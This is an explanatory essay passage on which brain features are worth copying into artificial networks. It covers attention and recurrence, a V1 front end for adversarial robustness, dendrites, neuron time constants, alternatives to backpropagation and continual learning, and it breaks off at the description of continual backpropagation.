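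Recurrent networks are hard to train on long texts because an error signal from the end has to travel back through every step. Over 100 steps, a signal multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows almost 14,000-fold.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has no such loops. It takes in all the words of a text together, each with a tag for its position, and calculates how much word i should draw on word j:

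aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes from words i and j, and the sum covers all the words that word i can draw on. Error signals can now pass directly between distant words, and a computer can process the whole text in parallel during training.

Engineers call this calculation attention, and experts disagree about whether it came from the brain. Fellous and colleagues say it draws on the cortical principle of devoting resources to relevant inputs. The Transmitter's essay argues that it has little to do with what neuroscientists mean by attention, and that neurons would struggle to multiply two sets of activities as the formula requires. Both can be right, because the two kinds of attention do similar jobs by different methods. That similarity is no reason to think engineers copied the calculation from neurons.

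A transformer compares every pair of words in a text, which means a million pairs for 1,000 words and 100 million for 10,000, while a recurrent network's memory stays the same size however long the text is. Developers have therefore brought recurrence back in hybrid models. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters in which recurrent layers replace most of the attention layers. The remaining attention layers retrieve specific items from earlier in the text, and the recurrent layers track a changing situation. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five smaller hybrids with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

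In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), a purely recurrent model averaged 53.1% on a set of language and common-sense tests, and a hybrid with the same kind of recurrent layer averaged 54.0%. Some such comparisons don't isolate the effect of recurrence. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) notes that one pair of 8-billion-parameter models also differed in how they marked word positions and in several other parts.

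Engineers copied recurrence, mostly abandoned it, and then partly returned to it because it saves memory. The newer recurrent designs differ from the brain's version. According to The Transmitter, they often use operations that are easy for a digital computer but have no clear parallel in neural circuits.

### A model of the visual cortex in front of an image network

Insertion experiments test a brain feature more directly than this history can. One of the best-known experiments concerns a weakness of image networks, which can misclassify a picture after changes too small for people to notice. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses them to find the most damaging change.

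Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 networks in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). Networks that better predicted the activity of neurons in the first visual area, V1, also resisted attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85. They then replaced the first block of ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, with a fixed model of V1, trained the rest on ImageNet in the usual way, and named the result VOneNet. The V1 model had 512 channels of edge filters, with angles and sizes drawn from measurements in monkeys. Half the channels responded to an edge at an exact position and half tolerated small shifts. Each unit also added random noise with a variance equal to its activity, much as real neurons do.

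The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly. Corruptions are ordinary kinds of damage such as blur and fog.

| Network | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| ResNet50 trained on attacked images | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50 trained with added noise and altered styles | 17.3 | 52.6 | 74.1 |
| VOneNet | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |

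The baselines include two of the best defences of the time. VOneNet resisted attacks almost as well as a network trained on attacked images, lost less accuracy on clean images, and took much less computing power to train. But an engineer who expects only clean images would do better with the ordinary network.

Dapello and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points and raised accuracy on clean images by 2.6. Noise alone doesn't explain the benefit, because adding it to an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half the improvement. When the team spread the filter settings evenly over the biological range, instead of matching the proportions found in monkeys, average accuracy across the three tests fell by only 0.4 points. The experiment therefore supports copying noisy edge filters but not the detailed statistics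 of V1.

Later work found that the benefit depends on the rest of the network. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, tested the V1 model with two convolutional networks on a set of small images. The model improved one network's accuracy on corrupted images by 10.3% relative to the baseline, but the other's by only 2.8%. Adding a model of the retina in front raised the gains to 18.1% and 20.7%, again with a small loss on clean images. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reports that another fixed filter, modelled on electrical links between cells in the retina, helped several networks resist attacks. CLIP and DINOv2 learn their first filters from data, and these experiments don't show whether a fixed model of early vision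 would improve models trained at their scale.

### Units with dendrites

A biological neuron's dendrites do more than collect signals, because each branch can respond nonlinearly before the cell body combines the results. In a simple artificial version with K branches, the output is

h = Σⱼ f(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ holds the weights of branch j, and the sum runs over the K branches.

Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, built a similar network in which each branch belonged to a single neuron and usually received only part of the image. On CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, the versions with restricted inputs reached up to 57.0% accuracy, and a version in which every branch received the whole image reached 60.1%. An ordinary fully connected network reached 49.1%. On five image datasets,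 the restricted versions matched the ordinary network's best accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer weights.

This baseline is weak for judging whether dendrites are useful, because convolutional networks had passed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about a decade earlier. Chavlis and Poirazi also ran some stricter comparisons. Restricting the inputs to ordinary units made those networks more efficient too, and the advantage of dendrites shrank when the comparison network had equally few connections placed at random. Some advantage remained, but engineers can get part of the benefit from local inputs and sparse connections without dendrites.

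Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a team that includes Poirazi, made the comparison fairer. An ordinary layer with D inputs and D units has D² weights. A layer of units with K branches each has K times as many weights for the same number of units, so to keep the total equal it must have fewer units:

K × D′² = D², so D′ = D/√K

With D = 8 and K = 4, the dendritic layer has four units instead of eight, and both layers have 64 weights. Wu and colleagues rebuilt ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, this way and trained it on ImageNet. With the same number of weights and calculations, the dendritic network performed about as well as the ordinary one, as long as the dendritic network had at least a quarter as many units as the standard ResNet-18. The same was true after the team removed 85% of the weights.

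Dendrites therefore added little to what the network could learn. Their advantage was that fewer units had to send signals to the next layer. Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much. Brains, like chips, spend a lot of energy sending signals over long distances. Copying dendrites could be useful on such hardware even if accuracy stays the same.

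Dendrites may help more in other settings. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) describes a network with active dendrites that learned many reward-based tasks far better than an ordinary network with 500,000 more weights. But the network with dendrites also kept most of its units inactive at any moment, which may explain some of the difference.

### Neurons with different time constants

A neuron gradually loses the voltage that its inputs have built up. Its *time constant*, τ, sets how quickly:

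V(t) = V(0)e^(−t/τ)

A neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds keeps less than 1% of its voltage after 100 milliseconds, while one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds keeps 37%. Time constants vary widely among real neurons, which could be an accident of development or a way to follow events at different speeds.

Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, compared recurrent networks of spiking neurons in which every neuron had the same time constants with networks in which each neuron could learn its own. For the spoken-digit task, they first searched for the best shared values. Accuracy on that task rose from 71.7% with uniform neurons to 82.7% with varied ones. On spoken commands, it rose from 49.7% to as much as 60.1%. It did not improve on handwritten digits, in which timing carries little information.

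Varying the neurons added only 0.23% more parameters on the spoken digits. Other researchers had reached 83.2% accuracy with uniform neurons, but they used 1,024 neurons instead of 128 and enlarged the training data artificially. Variation can therefore improve a small spiking network on tasks where timing matters, with few extra parameters.

Later researchers built on the idea. In *Temporal dendritic heterogeneity incorporated with spiking neural networks for learning multi-timescale dynamics*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave each dendritic branch its own time constant and kept the number of parameters close to that of an ordinary spiking network. *The Role of Temporal Hierarchy in Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) reports that varying the time constants from layer to layer brought simple spiking networks within one percentage point of the best result for a spiking network on the spoken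 digits.

By 2025 the best scores on that task were far above those of 2021. *State-Space Model Inspired Multiple-Input Multiple-Output Spiking Neurons* (2025) lists about 95% for spiking networks, 96.3% for a network with continuous outputs, and 99.69% for a recurrent network given the sounds in non-spiking form. An engineer who only wants to recognise spoken digits would therefore have little reason to choose spiking neurons, varied or not.

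How useful a feature appears also depends on how success is measured. In *A Time-Variant Spiking Neuron from a Unified State-Dynamics Perspective* (2026), a neuron designed by Zheng and colleagues recalled 99.27% of individual bits correctly but only 86.27% of complete 20-bit words. Those figures are consistent, since 0.9927²⁰ is about 0.864. A newer neuron recalled 98.40% of the words.

Engineers use a similar idea outside spiking networks. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention, in which different parts of the memory fade at different rates. An earlier design used one rate for the whole memory. Storing information for different lengths of time may therefore be useful even where leaky neurons with fixed time constants are not.

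### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge built in by people. Chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of moves, and speech recognition improved when statistical learning replaced rules about words and the vocal tract. In his account, built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later holds back progress.

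Sutton was mainly writing about human knowledge of chess, language and vision, but his argument also applies to details copied from neurons. A feature can help in a small experiment and do harm in a larger one. As an invented example, suppose a network's error falls with computing power C as 10C^(−0.1), and a brain feature changes this to 6C^(−0.05). The feature reduces the error from 5.0 to 4.2 with 1,000 units of computing power, but raises the error from 2.5 to 3.0 with a million units.

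The history of computer vision fits Sutton's argument fairly well. He observed that deep networks had discarded most of the hand-designed methods of earlier vision research and kept little more than convolution. Vision transformers have since dropped much of that too. Dapello and colleagues, who favour learning from the brain, acknowledged in 2020 that recent advances had come mostly from more computing power and larger labelled datasets.

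Fellous and colleagues reply that AI also needed new ideas, and that perceptrons, convolution, reinforcement learning and attention did not come from enlarging earlier systems. Some of the general methods Sutton favours also have counterparts in biology. Animals learn from rewards, and dopamine seems to carry the error signal that his own method uses. The bitter lesson is therefore a stronger argument against copying the brain's details than against copying its general ways of learning.

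This reply also has a weakness, because a machine learning method can resemble something in the brain without having been copied from it. Sutton and Barto did not need recordings of dopamine neurons to develop temporal-difference learning, so its success doesn't show that studying neurons is the best way to find the next method. Convolution is better evidence for that, since engineers took its local filters and hierarchy from the visual cortex.

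Etter adds that failed attempts to copy the brain often reflect a poor understanding of it. That may be true, but the same explanation would excuse almost any failure. It is fairer to measure whether a feature's benefit lasts as networks grow. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) shows how to do this for recurrence and other alternatives to full attention. The researchers trained ten designs at four sizes, used the three smaller sizes to predict how each design would improve with more data, and checked the predictions against the largest. Researchers rarely test brain-inspired features this way, so for many of them the only evidence is a gain in a small network.

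## Whether the brain's way of assigning credit is worth copying

Researchers have tested brain features almost entirely in networks trained by backpropagation. Neurons probably can't carry out backpropagation in its usual form, so brains must have another way of working out which connections to change. This method could be a good solution or a result of the limits of living tissue.

### Backpropagation in a small network

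Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which connections should change, and in which direction, to improve behaviour. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should then expect the sound less, but the smell as much as before.

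In a network with one hidden layer, backpropagation makes these changes:

h = f(W₁x), ŷ = W₂h, e = ŷ − y

ΔW₂ = −η e hᵀ

ΔW₁ = −η [(W₂ᵀe) ⊙ f′(W₁x)] xᵀ

Here x is the input, h the hidden activity, ŷ the prediction and y the correct answer. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The term W₂ᵀe carries the output errors e back through the weights W₂.

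Suppose the bear's network has one input for the river, one hidden unit, and one output each for the sound and the smell. Every weight is 1, and f leaves its input unchanged. The network predicts 1 for both outputs, but the correct answers are 0 and 1, so the errors are 1 and 0. With η = 0.1, the weight from the hidden unit to the sound falls to 0.9, and the weight to the smell stays at 1. The error at the hidden unit is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the weight from the river also falls to 0.9. The network now predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the sound and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the smell. The prediction for the sound has improved, but the prediction for the smell, which was correct, is now too low.

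### What neurons could hardly do

Backpropagation uses the weight from the hidden unit to the sound twice, once to make the prediction and once to send the error back. Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second connection of exactly the same strength to carry the error back. When the first weight fell to 0.9, the second would have to fall to 0.9 too. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

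Backpropagation also has separate forward and backward phases, but an animal has to keep perceiving while it learns. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists the separate phases among the reasons to doubt that the cortex learns by backpropagation.

The third difficulty is storage. The change in W₁ depends on the input x and on the slope of f during the forward phase, so each neuron would have to store both until the error arrived, even as new input came in.

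A brain might still approximate backpropagation. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) simulated a cortex in which some neurons carry predictions and others carry errors. Both kinds are active all the time, so the model needs no separate phases, and it learns its feedback weights instead of copying them. It did as well as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation, while two earlier models that compute errors inside dendrites did worse when errors had to cross more than two brain areas. However, small differences among the model's error neurons disrupted learning, although it tolerated large differences among its prediction neurons.

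### Four kinds of local learning

In *feedback alignment*, a fixed table of random weights, B, replaces W₂ᵀ:

ΔW₁ = −η [(Be) ⊙ f′(W₁x)] xᵀ

If the random feedback weight from the sound is 0.5, the hidden error in the bear's network is 0.5 instead of 1, so the weight from the river falls to 0.95, moving in the right direction but only half as far. A random weight could equally be negative and push the river's weight the wrong way at first. Feedback alignment works because the forward weights adapt during training until the random feedback becomes useful. A version called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer, so the layers don't have to wait for one another.

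*Predictive coding* treats the activity of hidden units as adjustable too. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network's "energy" is the total squared error of these predictions:

E = ½ Σ |hₖ − f(Wₖhₖ₋₁)|²

To learn, the network holds its input and output at the correct values and lets the hidden units settle where the energy is lowest. Only then does it change the weights, using the activity and errors at each connection. In the bear's network, the energy is

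E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

which is lowest when h = 2/3. The hidden unit has fallen from 1 to 2/3, so the network now predicts too little smell as well as too much sound. It therefore strengthens the connection to the smell while weakening the one to the sound.

*Equilibrium propagation* compares two settled states of a network. First the network settles freely. Then a weak nudge moves its outputs towards the correct answer, and it settles again. If C is the error at the output and β the strength of the nudge, the nudged network minimises F = E + βC, and

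∂C/∂W ≈ (1/β) [∂F/∂W (nudged) − ∂F/∂W (free)]

In many such networks, a connection therefore strengthens if the product of the activities at its two ends rises after the nudge. Suppose the activities are 0.6 and 0.5 before a nudge of strength 0.1, and 0.6 and 0.55 after it. The product rises from 0.30 to 0.33, so the weight changes in proportion to 0.03/0.1 = 0.3.

Neither method avoids every problem with backpropagation. Standard predictive coding still needs matching forward and backward weights, although Song and colleagues point out that the two stay equal if they start equal, because both change by the same amount. Both methods also need time to settle.

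The simplest local rules rely on a *global signal*, such as a burst of dopamine, that reaches many neurons at once. In one version, each unit varies its activity at random and keeps the variations that came before a better result:

Δwᵢⱼ = η (R − R̄) ξᵢ xⱼ

R is the reward, R̄ the expected reward, ξᵢ the random variation in unit i, and xⱼ the activity of the unit that sends it a signal. This rule needs no backward connections, but when thousands of units vary at once, each has only a tiny effect on the reward. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) notes that equilibrium propagation gives less noisy estimates than rules of this type. Etter suggests that dopamine is more likely to control when synapses change, while local signals control how they change.

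Local rules may also need memory. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes a rule, devised by Kyle Daruwalla, in which each unit adjusts as feedback arrives, without waiting for the whole network. The rule requires a working memory alongside the synapses.

### Results on the same tasks

Early results were discouraging. In a 2018 comparison by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, feedback alignment and a related method did well on small images of digits and objects but fell far behind backpropagation on ImageNet, as Al Mubasher and Awad recount in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026).

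Researchers have since closed much of the gap. In 2019, weight mirror nearly matched backpropagation by learning feedback weights that resemble the forward ones. Product feedback alignment later came close with two sets of feedback weights, whose product replaces W₂ᵀ. In October 2026, Lin, Fan and colleagues replaced the fixed random feedback with small networks that learn to imitate the layers above (*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*). Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) combined predictive coding with equilibrium propagation and were the first to train either kind of network on full-size ImageNet (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*).

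The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each network classified correctly. The number in a network's name is how many layers it has, and ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer. Training differed between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Network | Score | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 44.2 | 69.2 |
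| Direct feedback alignment | ViT-Tiny | 0.7 | 73.6 |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | ViT-Tiny | 66.3 | 73.6 |
| Product feedback alignment, best version | ResNet-18 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Weight mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 77.1 |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | VGG10 | 66.2 | 67.7 |

Lin and colleagues' scores somewhat overstate how well their method works, because they divided each ImageNet network into three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation inside each block. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell as they used more blocks and therefore less backpropagation. A ResNet-32 scored 68.0% with backpropagation throughout, 55.4% with four blocks and 50.5% with 16.

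Methods that send no error back through the network do much worse than backpropagation. In the forward-forward algorithm, each layer learns on its own to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Its best ImageNet score in Al Mubasher and Awad's survey is 26.2%, while a standard ResNet-50 trained by backpropagation scores 76.2%. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or in a large language model.

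Ties on easier tests are weak evidence about this gap. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* reports that on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet, a forward-forward network scored 35.7% and a plain convolutional network of similar design scored 35.6%. But a predictive coding network has reached 55.3% on the same images, so the plain network was a weak baseline. Depth alone isn't convincing either, because although Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, they did so only on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes.

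Most of the methods that do nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet approximate its error signals. The network of Kerjan and colleagues is one example, because equilibrium propagation with very weak nudges makes the same weight changes as backpropagation.

### Whether backpropagation is the better algorithm

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton suggested that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He pointed out that a large language model has a trillion connections or fewer, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person. Backpropagation therefore seemed to store more knowledge in each connection.

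The comparison doesn't isolate the learning algorithm, because GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hinton has pointed out that people live for only about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain has roughly 100,000 synapses for every second of life. Language models have far fewer connections relative to their training data, so the best algorithm for a brain may not be the best for them.

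The ImageNet results are better evidence for Hinton's view because they compare learning rules in the same network with the same data. Backpropagation performed best in every comparison. If that holds for other tasks, local learning is a workaround for a limit of biological neurons, which can't send exact errors backwards.

Local learning may suit some machines. Lin and colleagues estimated that their method would compute a ResNet-32's weight changes in 0.78 milliseconds per step if all the network's blocks worked in parallel, compared with 3.45 milliseconds for backpropagation. Local learning could also save energy on chips where moving data uses a lot of it, and some analogue circuits settle into low-energy states by themselves, as equilibrium propagation requires. Kerjan and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether predictive coding networks would run efficiently on such hardware.

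### Settling before learning

Song and colleagues argue that the brain's rule is better than backpropagation for the kind of learning animals do. In their account, neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and synapses then change to make that activity permanent. They call this *prospective configuration*. Standard predictive coding works this way.

The bear's network shows the benefit. Backpropagation lowers the sound prediction from 1 to 0.81 and the smell prediction from 1 to 0.90. Predictive coding with η = 0.26 lowers the sound prediction to the same 0.81 but the smell prediction only to 0.97, because the strengthened connection to the smell makes up for most of the loss in the connection from the river.

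Song and colleagues measure this with *target alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the change a network should make to its predictions, r, and the change it does make, Δŷ:

alignment = r·Δŷ / (|r| |Δŷ|)

An alignment of 1 means that learning disturbs nothing that was already correct. For very small steps in the bear's network, alignment is 0.89 with backpropagation and 0.99 with predictive coding.

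Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, worked out why in networks without nonlinear functions. Let Mₗ be the product of all the weight tables above layer l. The changes in the predictions are then

backpropagation: Δŷ ∝ Σ aₗ MₗMₗᵀ r

predictive coding: Δŷ ∝ Σ cₗ MₗMₗᵀ S⁻¹ r, where S = Σ MₗMₗᵀ

The numbers aₗ and cₗ depend on the activity in each layer. In backpropagation, the tables MₗMₗᵀ turn the change away from the direction of r. In predictive coding, S⁻¹ corrects this, and the correction is complete if all the cₗ are equal, because S S⁻¹ r = r. Giving each layer its own learning rate can make the cₗ equal for a single example. In the bear's network, the weights to the outputs would have to learn 1.5 times as fast as the weight from the river, and very small steps would then leave the smell output unchanged. Predictive coding's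 advantage over backpropagation is largest in deep, narrow or already trained networks.

Song and colleagues compared predictive coding with backpropagation, using the best learning rate for each. Predictive coding did better when networks updated their weights after every example, had few training examples, or had to adapt when the meanings of the outputs changed. Networks trained with it also forgot less when they alternated between two sets of clothing pictures, and earned more reward on three standard reinforcement-learning tasks.

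These experiments used small networks and tested larger ones on CIFAR-10. They compared predictive coding with plain backpropagation, but engineers have other ways to reduce interference. One is to average over a batch of examples, which steadies backpropagation. Song and colleagues found that backpropagation depends on this averaging more than predictive coding does. Methods based on the *natural gradient*, which corrects each step for how the weights interact, also give an alignment of 1, but they have been little used in large networks.

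The success on ImageNet doesn't support prospective configuration either. Kerjan and colleagues used nudges so weak that activity hardly changed before the weights did, which Song and colleagues regard as an unnatural way to run such a network. When Kerjan's team set the outputs directly, as standard predictive coding does, results were about as good on CIFAR-100 but clearly worse on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The choice of loss probably explains part of that difference, because nudging also did worse with a squared-error loss. So far nobody has shown that letting activity change a lot before the weights do helps a large network.

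### Which rule brains use

Experiments on animals make a purely global teaching signal unlikely. Francioni and colleagues trained mice to control a brain–computer interface and found signals in the dendrites of individual neurons that depended on each neuron's role in the task. Disrupting these signals disrupted learning. Neuroscientists had previously doubted that living circuits were precise enough to give each neuron its own teaching signal, according to MIT's *neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals we learn*.

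Other evidence fits more than one theory. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, stimulated synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus for 200 milliseconds at a time. When activity rose halfway through, the synapses strengthened to 142% of their starting level, and when it fell, they weakened to 73%. Constant activity, high or low, caused no significant change. A rule that compares activity before and after feedback predicts this pattern. Jang and colleagues take it as support for backpropagation in the neocortex, but they tested the hippocampus, and prospective configuration can use the same rule.

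Some evidence favours prospective configuration or something like it. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that activity in the mouse visual cortex fits a theory in which feedback moves neurons towards desired activity before synapses change to produce it.

Another example comes from an experiment in which people moved a stick while a force pushed it off course. The force went one way when the background was blue and the opposite way when it was red. After a single later trial that paired the red background with the blue background's force, people moved differently on the next blue trial. Song and colleagues reproduced this in a small network with prospective configuration, because the force reactivated the hidden unit for the blue context. Backpropagation did not change that unit's connections, because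 the blue background had not appeared on that trial.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

Researchers could test the bear example in the brain by teaching an animal that one cue predicts two outcomes, then removing one of them. Backpropagation would leave the connection from the hidden unit to the remaining outcome unchanged, while prospective configuration would strengthen it. Under prospective configuration, activity in the hidden layers should also shift towards the pattern it will have after learning before any synapse changes. Finding neurons that signal errors would not show which method the brain uses, because the model by Max and colleagues has such neurons and can use either method.

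Brains might use prospective configuration only because it suits neurons, so engineers need a different experiment to decide whether to copy it. Researchers could train copies of one large predictive coding network on a stream of changing tasks, giving each copy a different value of the nudge β and tuning its learning rate separately. When β is close to zero, the network learns as it would with backpropagation, and when β is very large, the outputs stay at the correct answers and the hidden units move as far as they can.

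The experiments should also include ordinary backpropagation with the best available protection against forgetting, and give every network the same computing power. Equal computing power matters because Kerjan and colleagues needed about as many rounds of settling as the network had layers. If networks trained with strong nudges still learned new tasks as well and preserved old ones better as they grew, settling first would be a good solution. If weak nudges or ordinary backpropagation worked as well, there would be no reason to copy it on digital machines.

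## Learning continuously without losing what was learned

A brain keeps learning throughout its life. An artificial network usually stops learning when its developers release it, and improves only when they train a new version. Engineers would like networks to learn online, which means learning from experience as it arrives, while in use. Such learning is *stable* if the learner keeps its old abilities and can still acquire new ones.

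### Two ways to fail

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve the number 1, then on sums that involve the number 2. As the network learned the second set, it quickly lost its ability to do the first. This effect, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because both sets of sums depend on the same weights, and gradient descent changes those weights to fit the latest data.

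A network can also suffer a loss of plasticity, which means that after long training it learns new tasks less well than a fresh network would. The two failures need separate measurements:

forgetting = old-task score before new training − old-task score after it

loss of plasticity = new-task score of a fresh network − new-task score of the experienced one

Suppose a network translates 90% of Spanish test sentences correctly, but only 60% after learning Portuguese. That 30-point drop measures how much it has forgotten. If it reaches 80% on Portuguese and a new network would reach 88%, the 8-point gap measures its loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new things. It's easy to prevent one of these failures if the other doesn't matter, either by freezing the weights so that nothing is forgotten or by restarting the network for every task so that it loses no plasticity.

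### How much people forget

People forget a great deal. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned them. Relearning took about 58% less effort than the original learning after 20 minutes, 34% less after a day and 21% less after a month. People remember meaningful material for longer. Harry Bahrick tested people up to 50 years after they had studied Spanish at school, and found that they lost some of their Spanish over the first three to six years and then kept most of what remained for decades.

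People can forget even their first language. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could not tell Korean from other foreign languages, and brain scans showed no special response to it. Some trace may survive, because later studies found that adoptees learned Korean speech sounds faster than people who had never heard the language.

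Some forgetting in networks is less complete than it looks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which a language model had kept its knowledge but no longer tended to apply it to the old task.

The clearest difference between people and networks is how they respond to the order of training. Timo Flesch and colleagues taught both to sort pictures of trees by two rules. People did better when they practised one rule for a long time and then the other, a schedule that makes an ordinary network forget the first rule.

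### Fast and slow learning

One explanation for this stability is that the brain has two learning systems. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus records individual events quickly, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many events have in common. They called these *complementary learning systems*. The two jobs conflict, as a running average shows:

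m ← m + η(x − m)

Suppose m, the estimated chance that a shop is closed, is 0.02. Today the shop is closed, so x is 1. With η = 0.9 the estimate rises to 0.90, and with η = 0.01 it rises only to 0.03. The first estimate is a good record of today but a bad guide to the shop's habits, and the second is the reverse.

The best-known evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953. He could no longer form lasting memories of events but kept many from his earlier life. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether detailed memories ever become fully independent of the hippocampus.

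Today's language models have a rough equivalent. Their weights change slowly during training, while new facts can be added at once to their *context*, the text a model is processing. *In-context learning* is the ability to use facts or examples in the context without changing the weights. Most models lack a regular way to move knowledge from the context into the weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) tests an intermediate design, a "continuum memory system" whose parts update at different speeds.

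### Replay and sleep

McClelland and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus replays events to the neocortex, which then learns from new experiences mixed with old ones. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had found that place cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. When other researchers later interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay, rats learned mazes more slowly. Replay therefore seems to help memory, although these experiments don't show that it prevents new learning from overwriting old.

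If a programmer has no old examples to mix with the new ones, a second network can generate imitations of them. Replay also works in large models. Hou and colleagues report that models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned new text with almost no loss of performance on the old when training included a small share of the original text and a temporary rise in the learning rate.

Mixing old experiences with new ones during learning is probably a good solution, since it works in both brains and machines for the same reason. Machines may not need an equivalent of sleep, however, because a company can train one copy of a model while another serves users. An animal may need to sleep because it can't safely replay the memory of a chase while crossing a road.

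### Protecting important connections

Brains may also make some synapses harder to change. When mice learn a movement, their dendrites grow small bumps called spines, which hold synapses, and a few of the new spines last for months. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink the spines that had recently grown while mice learned to balance on a rotating rod. The mice lost the skill, but shrinking spines that had grown during a different task did not have this effect.

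Brains can also protect what they have learned by limiting when learning can happen. Etter describes a circuit in which one type of inhibitory neuron normally keeps a cell's dendrites quiet. Reward or attention signals activate a second type, which inhibits the first and briefly allows the cell's synapses to change.

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind turned the idea of protected synapses into *elastic weight consolidation*. After the network learns an old task, the method estimates how important each weight is to it. During the next task, the network minimises

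L = L_new + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the weight's value after the old task and λ sets the overall strength of protection. Fᵢ is the *Fisher information*, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answers with respect to that weight. It is large if a small change to the weight would noticeably change the network's answers on the old task.

A single weight shows the effect. Suppose the old task left it at w = 0 and the new task wants w = 1, with a loss of ½(w − 1)². The network then minimises

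½(w − 1)² + ½λFw²

Setting the slope to zero gives (w − 1) + λFw = 0, so

w = 1/(1 + λF)

The weight moves only to 0.1 if it matters to the old task (λF = 9), but to 0.9 if it hardly matters (λF = 1/9).

The penalties that protect against forgetting also reduce plasticity. In the same formula, if every old task adds a penalty with λF = 1, then after nine tasks the weight can move only a tenth of the way towards the best value for the tenth task. Kirkpatrick's network learned a series of Atari games with this method, but it didn't perform as well as a set of networks that each learned one game.

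### Renewing little-used units

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that loss of plasticity is a serious problem even where forgetting doesn't matter. They gave a network thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object from ImageNet. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers would achieve. Many units stopped responding to anything, the weights grew large, and the remaining units became more alike.

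Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, tracks how useful each hidden unit is:

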